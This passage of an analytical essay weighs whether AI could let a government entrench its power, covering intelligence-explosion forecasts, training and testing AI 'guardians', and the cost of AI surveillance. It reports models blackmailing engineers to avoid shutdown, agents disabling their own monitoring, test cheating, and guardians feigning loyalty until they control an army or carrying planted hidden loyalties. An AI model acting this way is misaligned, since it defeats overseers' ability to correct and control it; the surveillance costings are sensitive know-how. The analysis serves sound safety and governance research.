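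Doubling the pace of progress may require much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up needed by working backwards from METR's result. More compute also contributes to progress, so for AI to double the overall pace, software has to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, and the compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at around 12 times.

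This reasoning is much the same as in Davidson and Houlden's model, so it has the same weakness regarding experiments. It also shows that one fast year is weak evidence about *r*, because as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is a delayed benefit from training models to reason at length. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar jump in 2024, when the company started this kind of training. AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025, and both were roughly a doubling. This explanation would fit METR's lower figure for the industry as a whole, and it would make the jump a one-off gain that doesn't lead to further acceleration. METR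 thinks AI is now responsible for most of the faster pace, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't settle the question.

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss are similarly ambiguous. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's published figures for 13 models and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

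AI research assistants could explain that, but so could other things. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of later training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

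The 2026 evidence makes a large initial speed-up more plausible, because AI seems to have sped up AI research well before it could do all of the work. It leaves *r* almost as uncertain as before. It also suggests that the speed-up will build gradually rather than jump suddenly, as in Davidson and Houlden's main version. When they ran a gradual version, the chance of three years' progress in one year was still about 60%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 20% to about 30%, partly because they used more optimistic inputs.

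### What forecasters now expect

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson and Houlden thought this pace was near the fast end of what was likely. Their model gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the project's median forecast.

Events in 2026 have kept up with the scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop), Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the doubling METR found is several months ahead of the scenario. Cotra wrote in early November that METR's report pointed towards much shorter timelines than the *AI 2027* team had projected.

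By the end of that month, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, though 2028 or 2029 was possible. He expected progress to accelerate a lot after that, but was less sure of it. He was speaking with Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

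Erdil thought the evidence was too thin for so much confidence. Erdil saw a 10–20% chance, over the next three years, of a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on fixed compute and produces something like ten years of progress in six months, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Yet even Erdil's estimate is high by 2025 standards. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of ten years of progress in one year at 20%, even assuming that AI had already taken over the research. The two debaters agreed that the gap between their probabilities makes little difference to how seriously society should prepare.

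In 2026, Patel went from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting it by 2030. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics, where it had just solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research suits these systems even better. Mathematicians want new theories and understanding, which AI has been slow to supply, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change improves training, which it can test. Some AI research is still hard for AI, as OpenAI's 25% success rate on one kind of code shows. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the gains that AI companies describe.

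The evidence supports a moderate version of the first premise. Once AI can do all of AI research, it is somewhat more likely than not that the following year would bring several years' worth of AI progress. An explosion that finishes within days is unlikely, and so is one that changes almost nothing. Faster AI progress is not enough to establish MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim about a century of technological progress in a decade, because most technology also depends on physical experiments and factories.

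### From better software to a working state

A government that controlled the AI at the end of such an explosion would have excellent plans, designs and software. The AI could work through the hard cases in the government's constitution, write programs for its drones and draw up detailed blueprints for a robot factory. The government could also quickly send new software to any camera, phone or weapon it could already reach, which might make those devices much more useful within days.

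Better software gets more out of the chips and machines a country already has, but new chips, machines and drones would still require minerals, power and construction, however good their designs are.

Software also wouldn't give anyone the right to use it. The company that automates AI research may have no police powers, and the government may not control the company. Human decisions would still take time. For example, the head of the army might wait to hand over command until the guardians have handled a real crisis, and AI can't make one happen sooner.

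Sufficiently capable AI might take power without permission. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He thinks people could have little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

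A fast intelligence explosion would speed up a seizure of power, but the people who ordered it might not end up in charge. Christiano thinks no single current method is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a better method during the explosion, but a faster explosion would leave people less time to check it.

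## How soon AI systems could be trusted to keep a goal

However fast AI improves, the government in the example has to trust its guardians before it gives them the army, and more capable guardians aren't necessarily more loyal. The government has to store the goal without losing any of it, train the guardians to have that goal, stop the goal from changing as they learn, and check all this well enough to hand over power. Engineers could store the goal today, but the other three steps are unfinished, and checking will probably take the longest.

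### Storing the goal

A guardian's goal is stored somewhere in its weights. Keeping several complete copies protects the weights, but error-correcting codes can do so with less storage. Under certain assumptions, the noisy-channel theorem from information theory implies that, for a long enough file, some fixed multiple of the original storage can make the chance of an error arbitrarily small. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that today's best codes come close to the theoretical limit.

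A fire could also destroy a whole building. Suppose the government keeps copies of the weights at five sites, each with a 1% chance per year of a fire that destroys its copy, and replaces any lost copy within a month. If the fires are independent, all five copies will be missing at the same time about once every 40 trillion years. A war could destroy all five on the same day, so enemies are a greater threat to the weights than accidents.

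Error correction keeps an AI system's weights the same, but it doesn't ensure that they encode the intended goal or prevent an AI guardian from changing as it learns on the job.

### Training the guardians to have it

Nobody has fully solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goal its developers intend. Developers train a modern AI model until it behaves well rather than writing a goal into it, and more than one goal can produce the same good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents describing different sets of principles, then gave them identical training in how to behave. The models could end up with different values. Two guardians given the same training in enforcing the constitution might likewise disagree about a case that the training didn't cover.

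Anthropic's work on blackmail shows both the progress and the difficulty. In fictional tests, some of its earlier models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, but this reduced its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. Training on advice to people facing their own dilemmas worked equally well with far less text, although the advice resembled the test much less.

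They also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This training is close to what the government in the example would want to do with its own constitution, and it worked in situations that the documents never mentioned. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a guardian might be able to explain the constitution perfectly and still not hold the values in it.

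Models in use in late 2026 still disobey too often to be trusted to keep a goal. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more prone than earlier models to deceive people and go beyond its task. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) from the security startup Gray Swan, cheating rates range from 0.8% of test runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

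The difference between those two models suggests that developers can reduce cheating a lot when they can measure it. But a 0.8% rate, though low for a coding assistant, is high for a police force that nobody can dismiss.

A ruler might try to avoid the problem by making digital copies of loyal people's brains. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that this would transfer human goals in great detail, but that copies of one person could come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness. They also expect AGI designed from scratch to arrive before brain copying.

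### Why a dominant government has an easier problem

Much of the writing on alignment is about systems far more intelligent than people, built by companies racing one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only a simpler version of the alignment problem, for three reasons.

Human-level guardians would be enough, so the government wouldn't have to align a superintelligence. The guardians also wouldn't have to compete with unaligned systems, because a dominant government could ban those. The government could choose a design that was easy to understand, even if it was slow and expensive, and spend years studying how it worked. The guardians' values would also only have to be close to the intended ones. If their job was to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction, it might not matter how they handled borderline cases, as long as they stopped every clear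 one and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

The three authors think this version is likely to be solvable with enough time and investment.

The second reason is the most valuable, but it applies only once the government is dominant. Before then, a government that chose the slow, well-understood design would risk losing to one that didn't. If a rival were making three years of AI progress in one, a six-month halt to study the guardians would let the rival make a year and a half of progress. The first reason also weakens during a race, because a government that stopped at human-level AI might face opponents with much more capable systems. Even after winning, it might have to ban more capable AI, since human-level guardians might not understand what such systems were doing.

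So a government still in the race can't count on facing the easier problem. It would have to win with fast, competitive systems that it only partly understood, and if those systems had the wrong goals, they might end up in control instead of the government. A world government formed before AGI, or a coalition of most of the major powers, could take its time from the start. Everyone else would need trustworthy AI most during the race, before they had time to make it.

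A dominant government could also keep replacing its AI guardians with better ones, since guardians that kept their goal for ten years would give it ten years to build their successors. That helps if the guardians' goal drifts slowly, but much less if they have the wrong goal from the start and use their power to prevent anyone from replacing them.

### Keeping the goal while learning

An AI guardian would soon be useless if it didn't learn about new weapons, laws and kinds of crime, but learning about them could change its goal. Error correction wouldn't catch that change, because the computer would still be working properly.

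Whatever values today's AI models have are spread through the same weights as everything else they know, much as people's values are mixed up with their habits, intuitions and beliefs. Preserving those values therefore takes more than protecting a file that stores a goal. Goals also depend on concepts, and new facts can make it unclear how those concepts apply. An AI system told to protect free elections might learn that digital minds can copy themselves a million times overnight, and then have to decide whether each copy gets a vote. Its answer might be a sensible application of the old goal or the beginning of a new one.

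Experiments on current models give a rough idea of how easily later training changes trained values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that attempts to get harmful answers from several models succeeded about 2% of the time before further training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, and 20–60% of the time afterwards. The models' scores on tests of their values also fell. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2%.

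Other results are more encouraging. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), an average of 84% of the gains from safety training survived a later round of helpfulness training. But if each further round removed another 16% of what was left, less than a fifth of the gains would remain after ten rounds.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to damage models' values by training them to give bad medical advice, then tested their behaviour on other subjects. Scores on three broad tests of alignment fell by an average of 0.36 in an ordinary model, but by only 0.10 in one that had first been through reinforcement learning (training by reward) on traits such as honesty and fairness. The ordinary model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so we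 can't tell from this comparison whether the smaller drop came from training on those traits or would have followed any long reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Values also seem to last longer if a model learns them early. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models stayed better aligned after identical later training if their initial training text had described AI favourably. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar 2025 finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned through fine-tuning but not behaviour learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents survived reinforcement learning.

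Together these results suggest that a government should teach the guardians its constitution from the beginning and repeat the lessons whenever it retrains them. They also suggest that drift over a few rounds of training is manageable. They are weak evidence about a guardian that learns continuously for decades, because each experiment covers only a few stages of training and measures the result with tests that could miss changes nobody anticipated.

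As a further protection, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the government frequently reset most of its AI systems to a state that has passed thorough tests. A system that checks passports could be reset every morning, but one that runs a ten-year weapons programme couldn't. Copies with much less exposure to the subject would therefore supervise it and approve each new design. These copies could stop a catastrophic decision even if they didn't understand every decision the system made.

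The government could also put hard cases to the reloaded originals that MacAskill describes. A fresh copy has no history, but it still has to learn enough to judge the case, and the briefing could influence its answer. To check for this, the government could give several copies the same arguments in different orders. If their answers about the digital voters depended on which argument came first, the order of the arguments would be deciding the case rather than the constitution.

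A very cautious government could refuse to let its guardians consider such questions. It could ban the technology that raised them, or stop all progress in philosophy and science. That would make drift much less likely, and the government could do this early because it requires little understanding of how AI works. But it would cause stagnation, which a government that still had rivals could not risk.

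### What a vote among copies can do

Some drift would be random, as when an odd sequence of experiences makes one guardian go wrong. The government could deal with this by having several guardians judge each case separately and following the majority.

Suppose that nine copies vote and each is wrong 1% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least five copies are, and if their errors are independent the chance of that is

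126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ + smaller terms ≈ 0.000000012

or about once in 80 million decisions. (There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine.) If the government held such a vote a hundred times a year, on matters such as changing the guardians' own training, it would expect one wrong result in about 800,000 years. Two more copies would make errors about 27 times rarer.

The calculation fails if the copies make the same mistakes. The last column of the table shows the results if each copy's error rate is still 1% but one error in ten comes from a flaw they all share.

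| Copies voting | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if one error in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If the copies share a flaw, going from five copies to nine, or even to nine thousand, would achieve almost nothing. If the flaw were in the goal itself, all the copies would agree on the wrong answer.

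Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to share many flaws. The most honest model on Gray Swan's tracker cheats at roughly the rate assumed here, but nine copies of it would probably cheat on many of the same tasks. Voting among copies protects well against random drift but poorly against a mistake made at the start. The government could use guardians with different designs and training, but it would then have to align each design.

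### Checking before handing over power

The government could test a guardian by putting it in thousands of simulated crises. If the guardian behaves well in three million independent trials, the government can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in a million cases of the same kind. With enough chips, that many short trials might take only days.

However, the real cases have to be of the same kind as the tests, and a disloyal guardian might notice a difference. In an example from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a guardian could behave perfectly until someone showed it the two prime factors of a particular huge number. The guardian could check the factors instantly by multiplying them, but finding them from the number alone can be practically impossible, and testers could not see how it would respond without them.

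They propose supervising a guardian whenever it meets something it could tell was absent from its tests. They also suggest examining its internal computations, which might show whether it is trying to work out if a situation is real. Researchers have understood small parts of neural networks in detail, but studying all of a large network that carefully would take people far too long, though many copies of an AGI might manage it. The three authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend heavily and choose designs that are easier to understand could eventually build AGI that it understood well.

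Testing is also easier when the testers are as capable as the system they test, because they would notice any clue that could reveal to the system that it is being tested. A government that wanted stronger guardians could improve them in small steps, with several fast copies of the old version checking each decision of the new one. Every step would take time, which again favours a government without rivals.

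Current methods don't meet this standard. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on their blackmail tests, but that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action. A company can accept that uncertainty if it can withdraw the model, but the government would be giving the guardians the means to prevent a withdrawal.

### How far AI labour would shorten the work

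If AI could do alignment research, years of this work might take months. Early results are impressive where a test can score the answer.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers after seven days. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, it made no clear difference.

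Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known faults in models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. The agents' best methods reduced all ten and also worked on larger models. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a solution. The agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, since the people couldn't test and improve their ideas.

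In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a small example of one generation of AI aligning the next, which is how a government might hope to keep up with an intelligence explosion.

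The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, for instance by submitting the same model repeatedly to get a lucky score. Monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that such successes will extend to the most important decision, whether the next system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that somebody eventually has to make that decision by combining all the evidence. No test can score that judgement in advance. If people train AI systems to do research by approving work that looks convincing, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. This could happen even if none of the systems was disloyal.

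They also worry about shared errors, as in the vote. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a guardian. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. AI researchers that share weights and training could quickly produce thousands of such studies. In most sciences, later failures expose mistakes like this, but here the failure might involve a guardian that controls an army.

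Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on superintelligence, so their argument applies less strongly to a government that would accept human-level guardians. But they think people can reliably test alignment methods only on systems below human level, and the guardians would be just above that level.

Some tests also take time no matter how many researchers there are. Chen and colleagues tested methods that each needed about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could try hundreds. But they warn that harder faults may appear only after days of work, in which case alignment could improve more slowly than AI's other abilities.

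Faults that take years to appear would be even slower to find, but faster thinking would shorten the tests. A guardian that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could go through about seven months of simulated experience in a week, and ten years in four months. At 120 times human speed, ten years would take one month. The government could run thousands of these simulations at once.

Simulated tests would be only as good as the simulated world. It would have to contain ten years of believable politics, enemies and inventions, including some that nobody has thought of yet, and the guardian would have to believe it was real. Real events can't be sped up. If the constitution requires an election every four years, the government can watch its guardians oversee only one real transfer of power in four years and two in eight.

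A ruler satisfied with good test scores might therefore install AI guardians within a year of AGI, if AI had done most of the measurable work by then. A ruler who first wanted to see how the guardians behaved during real events would need at least several years, and more AI labour would do little to shorten that.

### Waiting too long or installing the wrong goal

A ruler may never get complete proof that an AI system will keep its goal, and could lose power while waiting for it. An average authoritarian ruler has about an 8% chance of losing power each year.

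Such a ruler might reasonably install guardians that are far from certain to be loyal. If the guardians have a 20% chance of having the wrong goal, and the ruler regards guardians with the wrong goal as no worse than losing power, waiting another year makes sense only if the extra work would reduce that chance to below 13%. A ruler with a 1% yearly risk of losing power should wait for almost any improvement. The least secure rulers are therefore the most likely to hurry and to end up with guardians that have the wrong goal.

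A guardian with the wrong goal would have the same protections as one with the right goal. Its weights would be stored at the same five sites, reloading the original would restore the mistake, and a vote among copies would confirm it. Good behavior early on would be little evidence that the goal was right, because a capable guardian with a different goal would have good reason to behave well until it controlled the army. It might then entrench its own goal faster than the government could have entrenched the constitution, since it wouldn't have to wait for ministers and generals to agree.

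Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if alignment fails, the most likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI, not a return to ordinary human politics. Unsolved alignment would therefore delay lock-in only if people waited to give AI power until they had solved it.

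## How soon surveillance and force could run without people

The third premise of the argument for fast entrenchment is that loyal AI systems could soon enforce a constitution even if every police officer and soldier quit. To do this, they would have to find out who is breaking it, decide what to do, and make people comply.

### People who can refuse

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees, one for every 180 citizens, and many more people informed for it. Thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready, but nobody gave the order to shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. The state knew a great deal about its opponents, but it still needed people who were willing to act on that knowledge.

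In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha commandos to storm the Russian parliament building. The commandos refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal is less likely to work when it comes from a single general, because a regime can replace one general much more easily than most of its soldiers. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The army went in without him, and he was later jailed.

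Rulers may also avoid giving orders they expect the army to disobey, because open disobedience would show everyone how weak they are. Forces that always obeyed would remove this restraint. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s with an AGI that closely imitated his personality, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could be a copy of him.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen.

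A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that follow that leader's orders even when the orders are illegal. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, but together the replacements would remove the people whose cooperation coups have needed.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone senior at an AI company could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving that person, and the army might then buy it without knowing about the loyalty. The model could pass every test, like the guardian with an accidental flaw, but in this case someone would have created the flaw on purpose.

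The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. They could then build up power before others understood what was happening. A fast software intelligence explosion would make this more likely.

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the checks that human staff provide. Developers and governments would adopt rules against using AI for coups and train AI systems to follow the law. Outside experts would audit models for hidden loyalties. Several institutions would have access to the most capable systems, and governments would buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

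An army of AI systems that refused illegal orders might be harder to misuse than a human army, because its refusals wouldn't depend on anyone's courage. But if one person could secretly rewrite the systems' instructions, the army would be easier to misuse than a human one. Safeguards against illegal orders and secret rewrites have to be in place before the army depends on AI, because afterwards the people who want them might not have the power to insist on them.

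A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI system with its own goals could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, though perhaps not desperate ones.

### Watching and judging

Most of the equipment for mass surveillance is already in place. Billions of people carry phones with microphones, cameras and location sensors, and cities have cameras in their streets. States have lacked enough staff to review what these devices record. AGI would be able to do this work, so a government with the chips to run it and access to the data could start very quickly.

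States were using AI this way by 2025. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a surveillance tool (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2025). The operators said the tool searched social media for plans to protest in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models, so the bans would not have stopped it.

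Judging means deciding whether someone has broken a rule and what should follow. It needs the same chips as watching, and the authority to make its decisions binding. A human may remain formally in charge long after AI has taken over most of the work. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to check each target independently. If the report is right, officers could still refuse to approve a strike, but they often had almost no time to find a reason to.

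Some punishments also don't require police or soldiers on the street. In February 2022, Canadian banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to protests by truck drivers within days of an emergency order. A federal judge later ruled the order unreasonable, but the protests had ended long before. A state that can freeze someone's money, cut off their phone and cancel their passport has a lot of power over them, even before it has robots.

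Companies control much of the data and most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Companies could refuse to help a government, as soldiers can. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. But a government would have to persuade far fewer companies than soldiers, and if one company refused, the government could try another.

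### The cost of watching everyone

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme form of surveillance in which a separate human-level AI system watches each person all the time. They think a dominant institution could manage with much less, but the extreme case gives an upper limit on the cost. They estimated that renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching all 342 million Americans would have cost $30 trillion, more than the US economy produced that year.

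Chips have become only a little cheaper to rent since then. *H100 GPU Cloud*, a guide from the rental company io.net, says that Nvidia's later H100 does roughly three times as much AI training work as an A100, so two or three H100s would replace the eight older chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a 2026 price of $2.82 an hour for an H100. At that price, a human-level watcher would cost about $7.50 an hour, or $66,000 a year.

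A government trying to rent millions of chips would also push up the price. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and chips for immediate rental had sold out. At this scale, the number of chips is a more useful measure than their price.

AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the computing power of all running chips grew by the same factor in 2026, it would reach the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of the year, enough for 15 million human-level watchers.

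Those chips are spread unevenly across countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The table assumes that each country uses its chips only to watch its own population.

| | Human-level watchers, end of 2026 | People per watcher | Attention per person per day |
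|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.8 million | 32 | 45 minutes |
| China | 1.5 million | 930 | 1.5 minutes |
| World | 15 million | 550 | 2.6 minutes |

No country could run a human-level AI watcher for each of its citizens in 2026. The Stasi had about one employee at work for every 750 citizens at any given moment, assuming 40-hour weeks, and China could run slightly fewer AI watchers per citizen than that. Export controls on chips therefore limit how closely China could watch its own people, as well as how fast it can develop AI.

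A cheap first filter changes the result completely. Suppose a simple program watches everyone and passes only the suspicious moments to a human-level system. If the filter uses a fraction *c* of the computing power of a full watcher, and passes on a fraction *e* of each person's time, then the hardware for one watcher can cover

1 / (*c* + *e*)

people. If both fractions are one in a thousand, it covers 500, and the cost falls from $66,000 per person per year to about $130. The United States would need chips equivalent to 1.8 million H100s to cover its whole population. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). China would need about 7.5 million and would have roughly 4 million, so it would have to use a cheaper filter or pass on fewer cases.

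Filtering speech alone would cost far less. People speak around 16,000 words a day. At ten cents per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), a model could process one person's transcripts for less than a dollar a year, and those of everyone on Earth for about $6 billion. Processing video would cost much more, and so would transcribing the speech, unless people's own phones transcribed it.

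These estimates are rough because nobody knows how much computing power a human-level system will need, and the comparison with the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) instead estimates how many copies of existing models the chips could run. By its estimate, hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which is equivalent to 33 million to 170 million agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) running without a break. The brain-based method gives about 47 million for all the chips sold by the end of 2027, which is within that range. With a model that needs less computing power, the paper's figure rises to 1.9 billion agents, or one for every four or five people.

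The number of agents the world can run has also grown faster than its raw computing power, rising 4.6-fold in one year while computing power rose 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If it kept growing that fast after 2027, there would be one top-model agent for every person on Earth within three or four years. But other people would be running many of those agents, and a government might need to watch the agents as well as the people. Making more chips wouldn't help much, because each new chip could run either a watcher or another agent to be watched.

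### False alarms and evasion

AGI would help a state even more with checking suspects than with finding them, because mass surveillance has always produced too many suspects. Suppose one American in 100,000 is plotting against the government, and a surveillance filter catches 99% of plotters while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 3,400 plotters and 342,000 innocent people. A human secret police would struggle to investigate them all, but assigning a human-level AI to watch each of them full-time would take only about 3% of the American chips in the table.

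The filter would still miss 34 plotters, and people who knew about it could try to avoid it by leaving their phones at home and speaking only in person. Large groups would find this much harder than small ones. If each member had a 5% chance of being caught, a group of three would have an 86% chance of staying hidden, while a group of 100 would have less than 1%. This assumes the chances are independent. In practice, one arrest could expose other members, which would make it even harder for large groups to stay hidden. Automated surveillance would therefore be much better at stopping a mass movement than at stopping one person with a dangerous weapon.

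How much that matters depends on how strong the government already is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution might not even need to suppress hostile ideas, because its essential supporters would be AI systems and the rest of the population could hate it without being able to threaten it. Before it is dominant, a government has to worry about strikes if its power stations and factories still depend on people, and about whom any foreign rivals are helping.

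The three authors' main doubt about control is cybersecurity. They worry that hacking could do much more damage in a highly centralised world than in a decentralised one. If a million police robots run the same software, one flaw could disable all of them or let an attacker take control of them. Using several kinds of software would reduce that risk.

Attacks on software have become cheap. In an experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that had been published but hadn't yet reached users. A government could install fixes faster than the public does, and it would have far more AI working on defence than any rebel. But to keep such tools away from its opponents, it would have to control ordinary computers as well as large data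 centres, and remove copies that people had already downloaded.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any previous transformative technology did. Cheap AI makes it easier to watch everyone, but it also helps small groups attack the surveillance system.

### Persuading people to agree

A government wouldn't need to watch people who would never rebel. MacAskill thinks the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably support its leader, because someone would have designed its members to do so. Most of them would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences. With good enough technology, parents or governments might choose children's preferences too.

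Designing AI citizens could begin soon after AGI, but designing human ones would take much longer because people who are already alive would remain the majority of adults for decades. A government that wanted faster results would have to change those people's minds.

A government would have to persuade a great many people before it could stop surveillance. If persuasion raised support for permanent rule by one government from 30% to 60% of Americans, about 137 million would still not support it, and the government couldn't identify them without some surveillance.

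A state that controlled every source of information might win over more people than one whose citizens could still hear other views, especially over many years. But people or machines would have to enforce that control, so persuasion couldn't replace enforcement at first.

Persuasion would be most valuable while the government still needed human soldiers. Winning over a few thousand officers might then matter more than winning over millions of voters.

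### Using force

Enforcement requires physical force, which software can't supply alone. Until machines can guard doors, search buildings and take suspects away, a government needs people who will obey orders to do it.

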